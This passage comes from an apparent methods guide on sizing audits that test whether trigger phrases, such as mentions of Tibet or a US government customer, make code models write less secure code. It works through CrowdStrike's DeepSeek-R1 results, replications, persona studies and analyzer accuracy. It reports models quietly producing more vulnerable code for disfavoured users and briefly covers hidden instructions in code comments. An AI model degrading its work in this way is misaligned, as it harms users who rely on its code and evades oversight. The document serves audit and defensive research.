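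Sternfeld and colleagues made that comparison, using security tests instead of an analyzer. They changed single characters, three characters or whole words in the prompts of another benchmark. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" made a model drop the check that stops an archive from writing files outside its folder. The model ran at a temperature of zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the change. Most edits at a given position had no effect, but overall the edits reduced security more than they improved it, especially with two of the three models.

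### Neutral text as a control

If meaningless edits can make code less secure, comparing prompts that contain a trigger with unmodified prompts can't show that the trigger's meaning matters, because any added sentence might have raised the rate. The baseline arm should therefore contain neutral text with the same length, position and grammatical form as the trigger. An auditor who suspects that the sentence "The customer is based in region A" is a trigger would compare it with the same sentence about other regions.

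The baseline needs several neutral sentences, because any single one may have an unusual effect. Suppose that neutral sentences of this form shift the overall rate by different amounts, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and that the trigger has exactly the average effect. With 1,531 completions per arm and a single neutral sentence, about 19% of audits using the ordinary test would find a difference between the trigger and neutral text. Spreading the same number of baseline completions over ten neutral sentences lowers this to between 6 and 7%. If the claim is about a topic rather than one exact sentence, the trigger also needs several wordings.

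Unmodified prompts are still the right comparison for a practical question, such as whether customers who mention their region get worse code than customers who don't. An auditor who wants to answer both questions needs a third arm.

### Planning for a range of baselines

The auditor has to measure the baseline in the same run as the completions with the trigger, ideally alternating between the two arms so that an unannounced model update affects both. The largest mistake would be to collect only completions with the trigger and compare them with a published rate. Lunghi and colleagues measured insecure shares of 41.0%, 62.0% and 45.5% for one model on three benchmarks, and CrowdStrike's baseline for DeepSeek-R1 was 19%. When baselines differ this much, a five-point rise over a published one is not evidence that the trigger had an effect.

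A rough estimate of the baseline is enough to plan for detecting a five-point rise, which never takes more than 1,566 completions per arm if labels are correct and completions are independent. But the same trigger may not cause a five-point rise at every baseline. In the running example, a trigger that only adds vulnerabilities affects one in twelve of the completions that would otherwise be secure. At a higher baseline, fewer completions would otherwise be secure, so the same trigger may cause a smaller rise.

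| Baseline rate | Rise if the trigger spoils one in twelve secure completions | Completions per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (Veracode, cryptographic algorithms) | 7.3 points | 411 |
| 40% (running example) | 5.0 points | 1,531 |
| 66% (Ma and colleagues, vague requirements) | 2.8 points | 4,292 |
| 88% (Veracode, log injection) | 1.0 point | 15,973 |

An auditor who expects a trigger to raise the vulnerability rate by a fixed number of percentage points should plan for the highest plausible baseline, or choose tasks that the model usually completes securely. If the trigger instead multiplies the rate by a constant factor, the auditor should base the sample size on the lowest plausible baseline.

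## Validation studies: how accurate analyzers are on generated code

An auditor planning an audit around an analyzer needs its sensitivity and specificity on code similar to the code under test. Few studies publish both. Most report recall (another name for sensitivity) and *precision*, the share of flagged completions that are vulnerable. If the study also gives the vulnerability rate of its labeled sample, the auditor can calculate J from these figures.

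### CodeQL and Semgrep against expert labels

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human verdicts on 1,080 Python programs. GPT-4o wrote ten programs for each of 108 tasks, criticizing and revising its own code. Each task targets one weakness from a public list of the 25 most dangerous. One reviewer checked every program for its target weakness, and another independently checked one program per task. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.94, where 1 means two raters always agree and 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance. By the reviewers' verdicts, 39% of the programs were vulnerable.

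CodeQL had a recall of 34% and a precision of 67%. Out of every 1,000 programs, 390 were vulnerable, and CodeQL flagged about 133 of them. Since 67% of its flags were correct, it must have flagged about 198 programs in all, including 65 sound ones. It therefore wrongly flagged 65 of the 610 sound programs, or 10.7%. That gives a specificity of 89% and a J of 0.34 − 0.107, or about 0.23. (The conversions and sample sizes in this section are the writer's own arithmetic.)

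The same steps lead to a general formula, where p is the vulnerability rate in the labeled sample:

J = Se × (precision − p) / [precision × (1 − p)]

So J is positive only if the precision is higher than p. If 40% of the code is vulnerable, an analyzer that flags programs at random also has a precision of 40%.

| Source of the verdict | Sensitivity | Precision | Specificity | J | Completions per arm, 39% to 44% |
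|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1,521 |
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% | 89% | 0.23 | about 18,800 |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% | 68% | 0.22 | about 31,000 |
| Both analyzers flag the program | 30% | 76% | 94% | 0.24 | about 14,700 |

Detecting a five-percentage-point rise takes about 12 times as many completions with CodeQL as with correct labels, and about 20 times as many with Semgrep. The two analyzers have almost the same Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), but CodeQL needs fewer completions because it flags only 20% of the programs, and a 20% rate has less variance than Semgrep's 40%. Counting only the programs that both analyzers flag requires slightly fewer completions than using CodeQL alone. Counting programs that either one flags would raise the requirement to about 33,700 completions.

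Semgrep flagged about 40% of the programs, close to the 39% that reviewers found vulnerable, but the totals matched only because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. Of the roughly 421 vulnerable programs, Semgrep caught 227 and missed 194, and it also flagged about 210 that were not vulnerable. If the vulnerability rate rose to 44%, Semgrep's flag rate would rise by only 1.1 points. An auditor who judged analyzers by how closely their totals matched the reviewers' would choose Semgrep over CodeQL and then need far more completions to detect the same rise.

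The paper reports that 65% of Semgrep's verdicts and 61% of CodeQL's matched the reviewers' labels, but its recall and precision figures imply 63% and 68%. An analyzer that never flagged anything would also match 61% of the labels. If CodeQL matched only that many while flagging 20% of the programs, its J would be about 0.09 and the audit would need about 118,000 completions per arm. The recall and precision figures are probably the better guide because they reproduce both analyzers' published flag rates.

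### Exploits, security tests and a language model judge

The analyzers did worse in tests by Lunghi and colleagues, who ran Semgrep and Bandit on three sets of Python tasks, each with a different source of reference labels. The table shows the results for programs generated by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, with J calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Task set | Reference label | Working programs | Insecure | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | J, with 95% margin |
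|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | Live exploits | 166 | 41.0% | 34.3% | 32% | 64% | −0.03 ± 0.15 |
| SecEvalPlus | Security tests | 347 | 62.0% | 3.5% | 4% | 98% | 0.02 ± 0.04 |
| RiskyPy | Language model judge | 211 | 45.5% | 89.6% | 94% | 14% | 0.08 ± 0.08 |

All three margins include zero. They are also too narrow, because they treat the programs as independent even though the model attempted each task three times. For the two Qwen models in the study, J lies between −0.02 and 0.13, and the highest value comes from only 12 programs. If the estimates in the table are exactly right, detecting a five-point rise would take about 98,000 completions per arm on RiskyPy and about 580,000 on SecEvalPlus, whereas with correct labels it would take fewer than 1,600 on either.

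The analyzers flagged too few programs on SecEvalPlus and too many on RiskyPy. On SecEvalPlus they flagged only 12 of the 347 programs, since many of the targeted weaknesses leave no pattern in the code for a rule to match. On RiskyPy they flagged 189 of 211, but 99 of those were secure according to the judge. Their sensitivity on RiskyPy was 94%, but that is of little use because they also flagged 86% of the secure programs.

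These figures don't transfer directly to an audit. They cover only programs that work, and an analyzer may be more or less accurate on broken code. The figures also depend on the choice of tasks. RiskyPy includes a task only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a solution to it, which makes a high flag rate almost inevitable.

The reference labels also cover different weaknesses from the analyzers' rules. Each exploit or security test covers only a particular attack. If an analyzer correctly flags some other weakness in a program that passes the test, that flag counts as a false positive and J falls. The labels from Firouzi and Ghafari are similarly limited because the reviewers looked only for each task's target weakness. Both analyzers often reported other weaknesses, and nobody checked whether those were real. An auditor who counts any weakness might find a higher J than these studies imply, or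 a lower one if the analyzers miss most of the other weaknesses.

### Why some studies report much higher accuracy

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, labeled 50 completions in each of eight languages to check the analyzer they built for Meta's code security benchmark. They found 96% precision and 79% recall. The analyzer flagged about 30% of completions across the whole benchmark. If it flagged a similar share of the labeled completions, its J was about 0.77, and detecting a five-point rise would take about 2,300 completions per arm, far fewer than CodeQL or Semgrep would need in the study of GPT-4o's programs.

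The benchmark's design helps explain this. Bhatt and colleagues used the same analyzer to find insecure lines in open-source code, then built the tasks from those lines. A model that repeats the original mistake is therefore likely to write code that the analyzer has a rule for. RiskyPy is also weighted toward code that analyzers flag, but its judge assesses whether an attacker could exploit the program in the context of the task, while Bhatt and colleagues counted insecure coding practices in general. They would count a call to a risky function with harmless input as insecure, but RiskyPy's judge may not. So J depends on the tasks and the definition of a vulnerability as much as on the analyzer.

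*A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* also reports results favorable to analyzers. Three experts labeled 300 snippets, and their verdicts agreed with those of three tools combined in 87.3% of cases. J cannot be calculated from the agreement rate alone. With 40% of the snippets vulnerable, J would be 0.68 if all the tools' errors were missed vulnerabilities and 0.79 if all were false positives. With 20% vulnerable, those values would be 0.37 and 0.84. The paper lists false positives (3.5%) and false negatives (2.0%), but these account for less than half of the 12.7% disagreement. Agreement also varied by weakness, from 94.2% for injection flaws to 78.1% for path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder.

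Other published figures give only an upper bound on J. On the Copilot code mentioned by Santos de Moura and colleagues, CodeQL found the target weakness in only a quarter as many samples as manual inspection did. Even if every CodeQL finding was correct, J can't have been higher than 0.25. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) gives a single example, a program with a command injection flaw in which CodeQL found nothing even with its extended rules. This confirms that CodeQL misses some flaws, but one example can't be used to estimate how often.

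### Checking only the flagged code, or only the rest

Many researchers validate an analyzer by reviewing a sample of its warnings. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this in a study of vulnerabilities that recur across web applications written by the same model. They used CodeQL and Semgrep to label applications from six models, and an expert reviewed flagged code from a random subset. Precision was 82% for CodeQL and 74% for Semgrep. They argue that because their method compares rates between models rather than counting total vulnerabilities, these figures suggest their metrics are "conservative".

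The argument would hold if the analyzers were equally accurate on every model's code, since equal error rates only shrink the difference between models. But precision isn't enough to determine whether the error rates are equal or how much they shrink the difference. At a 40% vulnerability rate, an analyzer with 82% precision has a J of about 0.85 times its sensitivity. J could therefore be anywhere from nearly zero to 0.85, depending on how many vulnerabilities the analyzer misses, and reviewing only flagged code doesn't measure that.

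An analyzer can be equally precise on two models' code and still show a false difference between their vulnerability rates. Suppose both models write vulnerable code 40% of the time, and the analyzer's precision is 82% on each. If it catches 60% of the first model's vulnerabilities and 45% of the second's, it will flag 29.3% of the first model's completions and 22.0% of the second's, a gap of 7.3 points even though the true rates are equal.

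In the results from Lunghi and colleagues, Semgrep and the judge rank two models in opposite orders. On RiskyPy, Semgrep flagged 90.0% of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs and 74.9% of Qwen2.5-72B's, so DeepSeek looks worse by about 15 points. According to the judge, 45.7% of DeepSeek's programs were insecure compared with 58.0% of Qwen's, so DeepSeek was better by about 12 points. Both models received the same 73 tasks, so task mix can't explain the reversal. The judge makes mistakes too, but its errors would have to differ greatly between the models to account for a gap of this size.

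A trigger audit compares a model with itself, so the code in the two arms will usually be more alike than code from two different models. But an auditor looking for a five-point rise can tolerate only much smaller differences in the analyzer's accuracy between arms than someone comparing models 15 points apart. A review that pools the flagged code from both arms can't detect those differences. The review would need to report precision separately for each arm and also include unflagged code.

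Precision also changes with the vulnerability rate. If CodeQL kept the sensitivity and specificity it had on GPT-4o's programs, its precision would fall from 67% to 14% when only 5% of programs are vulnerable. A study may also calculate precision per warning, as Kordonsky and colleagues did, while the auditor counts whole completions. A completion with three warnings is vulnerable if any one of them is correct, so the share of flagged completions that are vulnerable can be higher than the share of warnings that are correct.

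*Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) checked only code that the analyzers had not flagged. The study started with 1,355 Python samples from three collections of security-sensitive or vulnerable code, some of it written by language models. Bandit and Semgrep flagged 701 of them. A language model then searched the other 654 for possible weaknesses, and a software agent tried to exploit the candidates in isolated containers. The agent obtained at least partial evidence of an exploit in 95 of the 654 samples (14.5%). The flaws it often confirmed included weak random number generation and weak password hashing.

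If those 95 are truly exploitable, the two analyzers had a combined sensitivity of at most 88%. It was that high only if all 701 flagged samples were vulnerable and the agent missed nothing. The agent probably missed some vulnerable samples, because it tested only the 235 in which the language model suspected a weakness. The study shows that code with a clean report can still be insecure, but it doesn't provide specificity, so J can't be calculated.

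To estimate J, researchers have to review flagged and unflagged code. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports such a check on 40 outputs, balanced between code that CodeQL flagged and code that it did not. If f is the flag rate, P the vulnerable share of flagged code and M the vulnerable share of unflagged code, then

J = f(1 − f)(P − M) / [p(1 − p)], where p = f·P + (1 − f)·M

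The balanced design is sound, but 40 labels are too few to measure J. If an auditor labeled 20 flagged and 20 unflagged programs, and CodeQL were as accurate as it is on GPT-4o's code, the 95% margin around a J of 0.23 would be about ±0.19. The auditor would learn little more than that CodeQL is probably better than chance.

### When experts disagree

All of these calculations assume the reference labels are correct. To test their RiskyPy judge, Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, to label the same 50 programs as secure or insecure. The engineers agreed on 33 of the programs, giving a κ of 0.36. One labeled 20 programs insecure and the other labeled 33, which would give baseline vulnerability rates of 40% and 66%.

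One expert was stricter than the other and called the program insecure in 15 of the 17 disputed cases. Treating the more lenient expert's labels as the truth gives the stricter expert a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 50% and a J of 0.40. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% would then take about 8,700 completions per arm with the stricter expert's labels, compared with 1,531 with the lenient expert's.

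Firouzi and Ghafari's much higher κ of 0.94 probably reflects an easier question. Their reviewers decided whether a program contained one named weakness, while the RiskyPy experts decided whether it contained any exploitable vulnerability. The three experts who labeled 300 snippets with a standardized rubric reached a κ of 0.79. An auditor who gives reviewers a specific weakness and written rules can therefore expect more consistent labels, but those labels will cover fewer vulnerabilities.

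Experts also disagree about human-written code. *VulValidate* (2026) checks labels for C and C++ functions by running the code and looking for evidence of the reported defect. For functions from BigVul, two earlier human studies agreed at a κ of 0.55. In one of those studies, reviewers called 39 BigVul functions vulnerable but judged that none could be recognized as vulnerable from the function alone. Many completions are also single functions, and whether they are dangerous may depend on where their input comes from. The auditor can reduce such disagreement by telling reviewers what to assume about the rest of the program.

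Errors in the reference labels usually lower the measured J. If these errors are unrelated to the analyzer's, then

measured J = true J × (share of "vulnerable" labels that are correct + share of "sound" labels that are correct − 1)

If 85% of the RiskyPy judge's labels of each kind were correct, the factor would be 0.7, and the analyzers' true J on DeepSeek's programs would be 0.11 rather than the measured 0.08. Detecting a rise would then take about 48,000 completions per arm, roughly half the number calculated from the measured J. Unreliable labels may therefore make the analyzers look somewhat worse than they are, but they probably don't explain most of the poor result.

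The measured J can also be too high, because reviewers and analyzers may overlook the same subtle flaws. Firouzi and Ghafari describe a program that checks whether a redirect stays on an approved website, but an attacker could bypass the check with a specially written address. The analyzers reported nothing, and GPT-4o often presented this code as secure. The researchers caught this flaw, but if reviewers and CodeQL had both missed the target weakness in another 10% of the programs, CodeQL's true J would be 0.14, not 0.23. A second reviewer reading the same code may not find such flaws. Exploits and security tests are more likely to reveal them because they check what the program does when it runs.

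### How uncertainty in J affects the sample size

Even with perfect reference labels, a validation study estimates J from a limited number of programs, so the estimate has sampling error. The required sample size is roughly proportional to 1/J², so overestimating J by 10% makes the planned sample about 17% too small.

CodeQL's J of 0.23 comes from 1,080 programs, but these were written for only 108 tasks, and an analyzer that misses a flaw in one completion of a task will often miss it in the others. The 95% confidence interval would run from 0.18 to 0.28 if the programs were independent, and from 0.11 to 0.35 if the intraclass correlation of CodeQL's errors were 0.5.

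| J assumed for CodeQL | Completions per arm, 39% to 44% | Power if the auditor collects 18,800 per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (upper end, clustered) | about 8,300 | 99% |
| 0.28 (upper end, independent) | about 12,700 | 93% |
| 0.23 (published figures) | about 18,800 | 80% |
| 0.18 (lower end, independent) | about 30,600 | 59% |
| 0.11 (lower end, clustered) | about 78,500 | 28% |

The table keeps CodeQL's baseline flag rate at 20% because the auditor can easily measure it. An auditor who wants 80% power even if J is near the bottom of the wider interval needs about four times as many completions as the published figures imply. With 18,800 completions per arm, finding no significant difference in flag rates is decent evidence against a five-point rise if J is 0.23, but weak evidence if J is 0.11.

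A larger validation study would narrow the interval, but measuring a J of 0.23 to within 10% either way would require reference labels for about 5,200 independent completions. Labeling both arms of the audit by hand would require only 3,042 labels, and the comparison would then not depend on the analyzer.

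## Controlled trigger experiments and what their samples could detect

Several groups have compared code written with and without a suspected trigger. They rarely publish a power calculation, but the size of each arm often follows from the design, and the smallest rise the experiment could detect follows from that. (The test statistics, sample sizes and derived counts in this section are the writer's own arithmetic.)

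### CrowdStrike's Tibet result as a sizing problem

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories and added phrases to the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes each request. For example, one prompt told DeepSeek-R1 that it was generating code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The researchers tested 121 such configurations, ran every task five times in each, and used a language model to judge the code. These judgments gave a vulnerability rate of 19% at baseline and 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike, which sells security products, says that several phrases produced statistically significant changes, but it did not publish the test it used or the number of completions behind each rate.

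Fifty tasks, each sent five times, make 250 completions per configuration, and 27.2% is exactly 68 out of 250. If the baseline also rests on 250 completions and all completions are independent, the difference of 8.2 points is about 2.2 standard errors from zero. That is significant at the 5% level, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 15.6 points.

An auditor planning this comparison would have wanted more data. With 250 completions per arm and a 19% baseline, the minimum detectable rise is about 10.7 points. If the true rise is 8.2 points, such an experiment detects it only about 59% of the time, and 80% power takes 411 completions per arm. If the auditor knew the baseline exactly, about 195 completions in the trigger arm would be enough. (This uses the baseline's smaller variance to set the false alarm threshold. The formula for a shared baseline arm of unlimited size gives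 232.)

However, the completions were not independent, because both arms used the same 50 tasks. CrowdStrike did not publish the per-task results required for the pairing formula, so the table uses an assumed ρ of 0.5, as in the running example.

| Assumption about the 250 completions per arm | z for the 8.2-point difference | Minimum detectable rise |
|---|---|---|
| All completions independent | 2.2 | 10.7 points |
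| Same tasks in both arms, uniform rise | 3.1 | 7.4 points |
| Same tasks in both arms, ω = 15 points | 2.4 | 9.6 points |
| Different tasks in each arm | 1.3 | 19.2 points |

Pairing probably makes the evidence stronger than the simple test suggests. The second row also applies if the claim covers only these 50 tasks. For a claim about coding tasks in general, the result would no longer be significant if the true rise varied across tasks with a standard deviation above about 23 points. If CrowdStrike compared 120 configurations with the baseline, about six would differ significantly by chance if no phrase had any effect. Correcting for this by dividing the 5% risk by 120 would raise the required z from 1.96 to about 3.5.

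Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike's report "might be cherry-picking", since it gives a rate for Tibet only in combination with industrial control systems. The full data could probably settle this. CrowdStrike lists 25 contextual phrases and nine geopolitical ones, counting "none" in each list. Thirteen of the contextual phrases refer to particular organizations. If the researchers used those 13 without a geopolitical phrase and combined the other 12 with all nine geopolitical options, they would have had exactly 121 configurations. Tibet would then appear in 12 configurations, totaling 3,000 completions, and another 3,000 completions would have the same contexts without a place or group.

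Those two sets could detect an average rise of about three points if they are treated as independent. For a claim about tasks in general, the smallest rise that 50 tasks could detect would still be about six points if ω is 15. But a single planned test of Tibet across all contexts would answer Uren's objection much better than one rate from one configuration.

### Tibet or industrial control systems?

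The prompt that produced the 27.2% rate mentioned both an industrial control system and Tibet. The prompt for the 19% baseline mentioned neither, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the political trigger.

Earlier figures from the same company suggest a closer comparison. The Washington Post reported them in September 2025, and Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes the passage. Industrial control systems were the riskiest type of request, with flaws in 22.8% of answers even without a political trigger. This rate is exactly 57 out of 250, so it may well come from the same experiment. If it does, adding Tibet to the request raised the rate by 4.4 points, from 22.8% to 27.2%.

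With 250 independent completions per arm, this smaller difference has a z of only 1.1 and a confidence interval from −3.2 to 12.0 points. Detecting it with 80% power would take 1,517 completions per arm. The Post itself said only that requests for Tibet, Taiwan or Falun Gong were "somewhat more apt" to produce low-quality code. So there is reasonable evidence that the combined phrase made the code less secure, but these two rates alone are weak evidence that mentioning Tibet did.

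### How accurate was the judge?

The judge gave each completion a vulnerability score from 1 to 5. To check it, a human annotator scored 85 randomly selected responses. CrowdStrike reports that the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy and an F1 of 0.89. F1 combines precision and recall into a single number:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of vulnerable responses the judge caught, FP the number of sound ones it called vulnerable, and FN the number of vulnerable ones it missed. The accuracy of 91% and F1 of 0.89 narrow down Youden's J. For accuracy to round to 91%, the judge must have made exactly eight errors in 85 responses. With FP + FN = 8, F1 rounds to 0.89 only if TP is between 31 and 34, so the judge classified between 43 and 46 sound responses correctly. If all eight errors were false positives, J was 0.84 to 0.85. If nearly all were missed vulnerabilities,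 J could have been as low as 0.79.

That is far better than the analyzers in most validation studies, although J is known only to within about ±0.13 from 85 labels. If the judge was equally accurate in both arms, the true rise was about 10 points, not 8.2. The baseline is much less certain because it depends on how the judge's eight errors split between false positives and misses. If all eight were false positives, the judge would wrongly flag about 15% of sound code, and a 19% flag rate would correspond to a true rate of only 4 to 5%. If all eight were misses, the true rate would be about 24%. The same 10-point rise would roughly triple the vulnerability rate in the first case and raise it by less than half in the second.

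The validation sample also looks different from DeepSeek-R1's ordinary code. By the same arithmetic, the annotator found between 31 and 42 of the 85 responses vulnerable, or 36% to 49%. The sample may have included code from weaker models, for which the judge could be more or less accurate. The 85 responses also average less than one for each of the 121 configurations, which is too few to show whether the judge treated code for Tibet the same way as other code.

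### Refusals leave a selected sample

DeepSeek-R1's 45% refusal rate for Falun Gong prompts leaves about 138 of 250 completions in one configuration and increases the smallest detectable rise from 10.7 to about 13 percentage points. Generating more completions would restore the sample size but not the original mix of tasks.

Suppose half the tasks are simple, with a vulnerability rate of 5%, and half are hard, with a rate of 33%, for an average of 19%. If the trigger makes the model refuse 70% of the simple tasks and 20% of the hard ones, it refuses 45% overall. The code it still writes is vulnerable 25.4% of the time, although its rate on each kind of task is unchanged. If the two refusal rates are swapped, the overall vulnerability rate falls to 12.6%. In the most extreme cases, refusing 45% of tasks could by itself move a 19% vulnerability rate to anywhere between zero and about 35%.

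Comparing the arms task by task removes the effect of a changed task mix, but selection may also occur within a task. CrowdStrike found that the model sometimes wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning, often with system requirements and code snippets, before refusing in its final answer. If the plan's content affects whether the model refuses, the remaining completions are a selected sample even for a single task.

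Whether flawed code became more or less common in the Islamic State test depends on whether refusals are counted. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports flaws in 42.1% of code for an industrial control system run by the group, and a refusal rate of 61%. No whole number out of 250 gives 42.1%, so the researchers probably excluded refusals. If the model refused 61% of 250 requests, the rate is based on about 98 completions. The flawed share of the code it wrote rose from 22.8% to 42.1%, but flawed code as a share of all requests fell from 22.8% to about 16%, because the model wrote much less code.

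An auditor should therefore report the refusal rate separately, alongside both shares. Large changes in refusals are easy to detect. If a model almost never refuses the baseline prompts, a few dozen requests per arm are more than enough to detect a rise to 45%. But when refusals are that common, a rise in the vulnerability rate among the remaining completions is hard to interpret at any sample size.

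### Attempts to find the effect again

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the forum user gersonkroiz describes trying to reproduce the result with Aditya Singh during a research training program. They tested two of the prominent triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and saw no noticeable differences. They still saw none when they asked the judge simpler yes-or-no questions, such as whether the code was open to SQL injection, or when they used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a later version of Meta's code security benchmark, with a static analyzer in place of the judge. The triggers also didn't seem to make the model worse at solving ordinary programming problems.

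These samples were too small to contradict the original. With 100 independent completions per arm and a 19% baseline, the minimum detectable rise is about 17 points, and a rise of 8.2 points would go undetected 72% of the time. With the 282 benchmark samples, the minimum detectable change in the flag rate is about 11 points if the analyzer flagged 30% of the code, as it did in the first version of the benchmark.

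The first experiment also had a very different baseline, about 85%. A commenter who read the baseline responses agreed that they were insecure. In the original study, the added phrase made about one in ten otherwise secure completions vulnerable. If it did the same at an 85% baseline, the rate would rise by 1.5 points, and detecting that rise would take about 8,300 completions per arm. The post warns that the failure may be an artifact of the approach, since the original report leaves out many design details and its authors have no security background.

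A replication would be more useful if it were sized to detect a smaller rise than the published 8.2 points, which may be an overestimate. Detecting a rise half that size from a 19% baseline takes about 1,550 completions per arm. It would also need the plain industrial control system prompt as a second baseline.

Two later reports address the same general suspicion in other models. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials on five models in May 2026. In one test, it asked each model to build an administration console for either a generic user or a US government agency. Three of the four Chinese models wrote code with more flaws for the agency, roughly 130% more in the case of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote more secure code for the agency.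 The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five.

The 130% figure is based on the number of flaws, not the number of vulnerable programs, so a few very bad programs could account for much of it. If the firm had divided its trials evenly among the five models and four kinds of user, each combination would have had about 140 trials. At a 40% baseline, that is enough to detect a rise of about 16.5 points in the share of vulnerable programs. The firm calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment.

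Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports that Qwen3-Coder's code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defense contractor. The sample needed to detect such an increase depends on whether the 19% is relative or absolute. From a 40% baseline, detecting a 19% relative increase (7.6 percentage points) takes 666 completions per arm, while detecting an increase of 19 percentage points takes 105.

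### A persona study with no visible pattern

Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, tested whether the code a model writes differs with the user's background. They either gave no description of the user or described one of 18 personas, which combined three nationalities, three genders and two levels of experience. Two models wrote one solution to each of 1,055 competitive programming problems under each condition, and the researchers used Bandit to scan the code for vulnerabilities.

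For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, Bandit reported 916 issues in 16,117 programs, about 5.7 per 100. The count per persona ranged from 34 to 71, and the neutral prompt had 48. Gupta and colleagues conclude that there was no systematic pattern, but they report no statistical test of these counts. The highest count is a little surprising, because if every issue was in a different program, at least one of the 19 conditions would reach 71 by chance only about 2% of the time. Such a count would be more likely if some programs had several issues each.

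The neutral prompt produced 780 usable programs, and each persona produced about 850 on average. If each issue counts as one flagged program, the neutral flag rate is 6.2%, and the minimum detectable rise for a single persona is about 3.7 points. That minimum grows to about 5.3 points with the correction for 18 comparisons that the researchers applied to their other measures. So the study could easily have missed a persona that raised the flag rate by half. A 43% relative increase, the size CrowdStrike reported for the Tibet prompt, would pass the corrected test only about 17% of the time. A larger neutral sample would have helped, since all 18 comparisons depended on it.

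Because Bandit makes errors, a rise in its flags can understate the true rise in vulnerabilities. If its J on this code were 0.5, a 3.7-point rise in flags would mean a true rise of more than seven points. Competitive programming problems also offer few chances to write a serious vulnerability, and 908 of the 916 issues were of low severity. With the other model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Bandit found only 40 issues in about 20,000 programs. That low baseline would make a rise of about one point detectable, but results on these problems are weak evidence about a model writing login pages or database code.

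The study also has a selection problem, though not from refusals. GPT-OSS-120B often ran out of space before finishing its answer, on 275 of the 1,055 neutral prompts but only 177 to 228 per persona. About three quarters of the missing answers were to hard problems, so the finished answers in each arm cover different mixes of tasks. When missing answers count as failures, the model solved an average of 41.2% of the problems with a persona and 36.7% without one, and all 18 differences were significant. Among finished answers, the shares were 51.0% and 49.6%, so most of the apparent gain came from finishing more often.

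Personas also left traces in the answers, such as the culturally specific greetings in about 65% of Gemini's responses. A greeting is unlikely to affect Bandit's results, but a language model judge could often use it to identify which arm the code came from. An auditor who uses such a judge should first remove these traces, including comments and names that mention the trigger.

### What it takes to show that a trigger is harmless

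A confidence interval shows which effects a non-significant result can't rule out. If both arms of the 100-completion replication had shown exactly 85%, the interval for the difference would extend about 10 points either way. That range includes both zero and the 8.2-point difference in the original study. Comparing the two results directly gives a z of about 1.3, so they don't differ significantly.

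To support a claim of no important effect, the auditor can use an *equivalence test*. The auditor chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then tests whether the true difference lies within it. The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise as large as the margin and one to rule out a fall that large. If each test uses a 5% significance level, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

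In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) used this method to test whether models with and without instruction training were about equally susceptible to instructions hidden in code comments. They chose a margin of 10 points. The difference was 2.0 points, with a 90% interval from −5.5 to 9.5, which supports equivalence within 10 points but not within five. They treated each of the ten models as one observation because the claim was about kinds of models. Thousands of completions from the same ten models would not have made the estimated difference much more precise.

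In the running example, suppose the auditor wants to rule out a difference of five points at a 40% baseline. If the trigger truly has no effect, the auditor needs 1,645 completions per arm for 80% power, slightly more than the 1,531 needed to detect a five-point rise. An auditor concerned only about rises can drop one of the two tests and needs 1,188 per arm. If the trigger has an effect of two points, only three points separate the true effect from the five-point margin, and the required sample grows almost threefold.

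In the same study's main comparison, Munir and colleagues used 700 tasks per arm with one completion each, which avoids clustering from repeated completions. They kept refusals in the denominator, so the trigger could not change the number of observations. At a 40% baseline, 700 independent completions per arm would detect a rise of about 7.4 points, but would detect a five-point rise only 47% of the time. This sample size was enough for the very large effects they studied but would be too small for most trigger audits.

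Their two arms used different tasks, however, and the tasks with hidden instructions were much more security-sensitive. They acknowledge that the difference between the arms therefore mixes the effect of the instruction with the effect of the task. One reason they give for not using the same tasks in both arms is that the supplied code could already contain the insecure pattern, so a detector would flag both versions of a task. An auditor who asks a model to complete existing code can reduce this problem by checking that the supplied code is clean, or by counting only flaws in the code the model wrote.

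### A rise does not reveal a motive

A significant rise in a well-controlled experiment shows that the trigger changes the code, but not that anyone intended the change. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause and that it "seems unlikely" that DeepSeek trained its models specifically to write insecure code. The company suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative qualities, and that this affected its code. This would be a case of *emergent misalignment*, where training for one purpose causes unwanted behavior in unrelated tasks.

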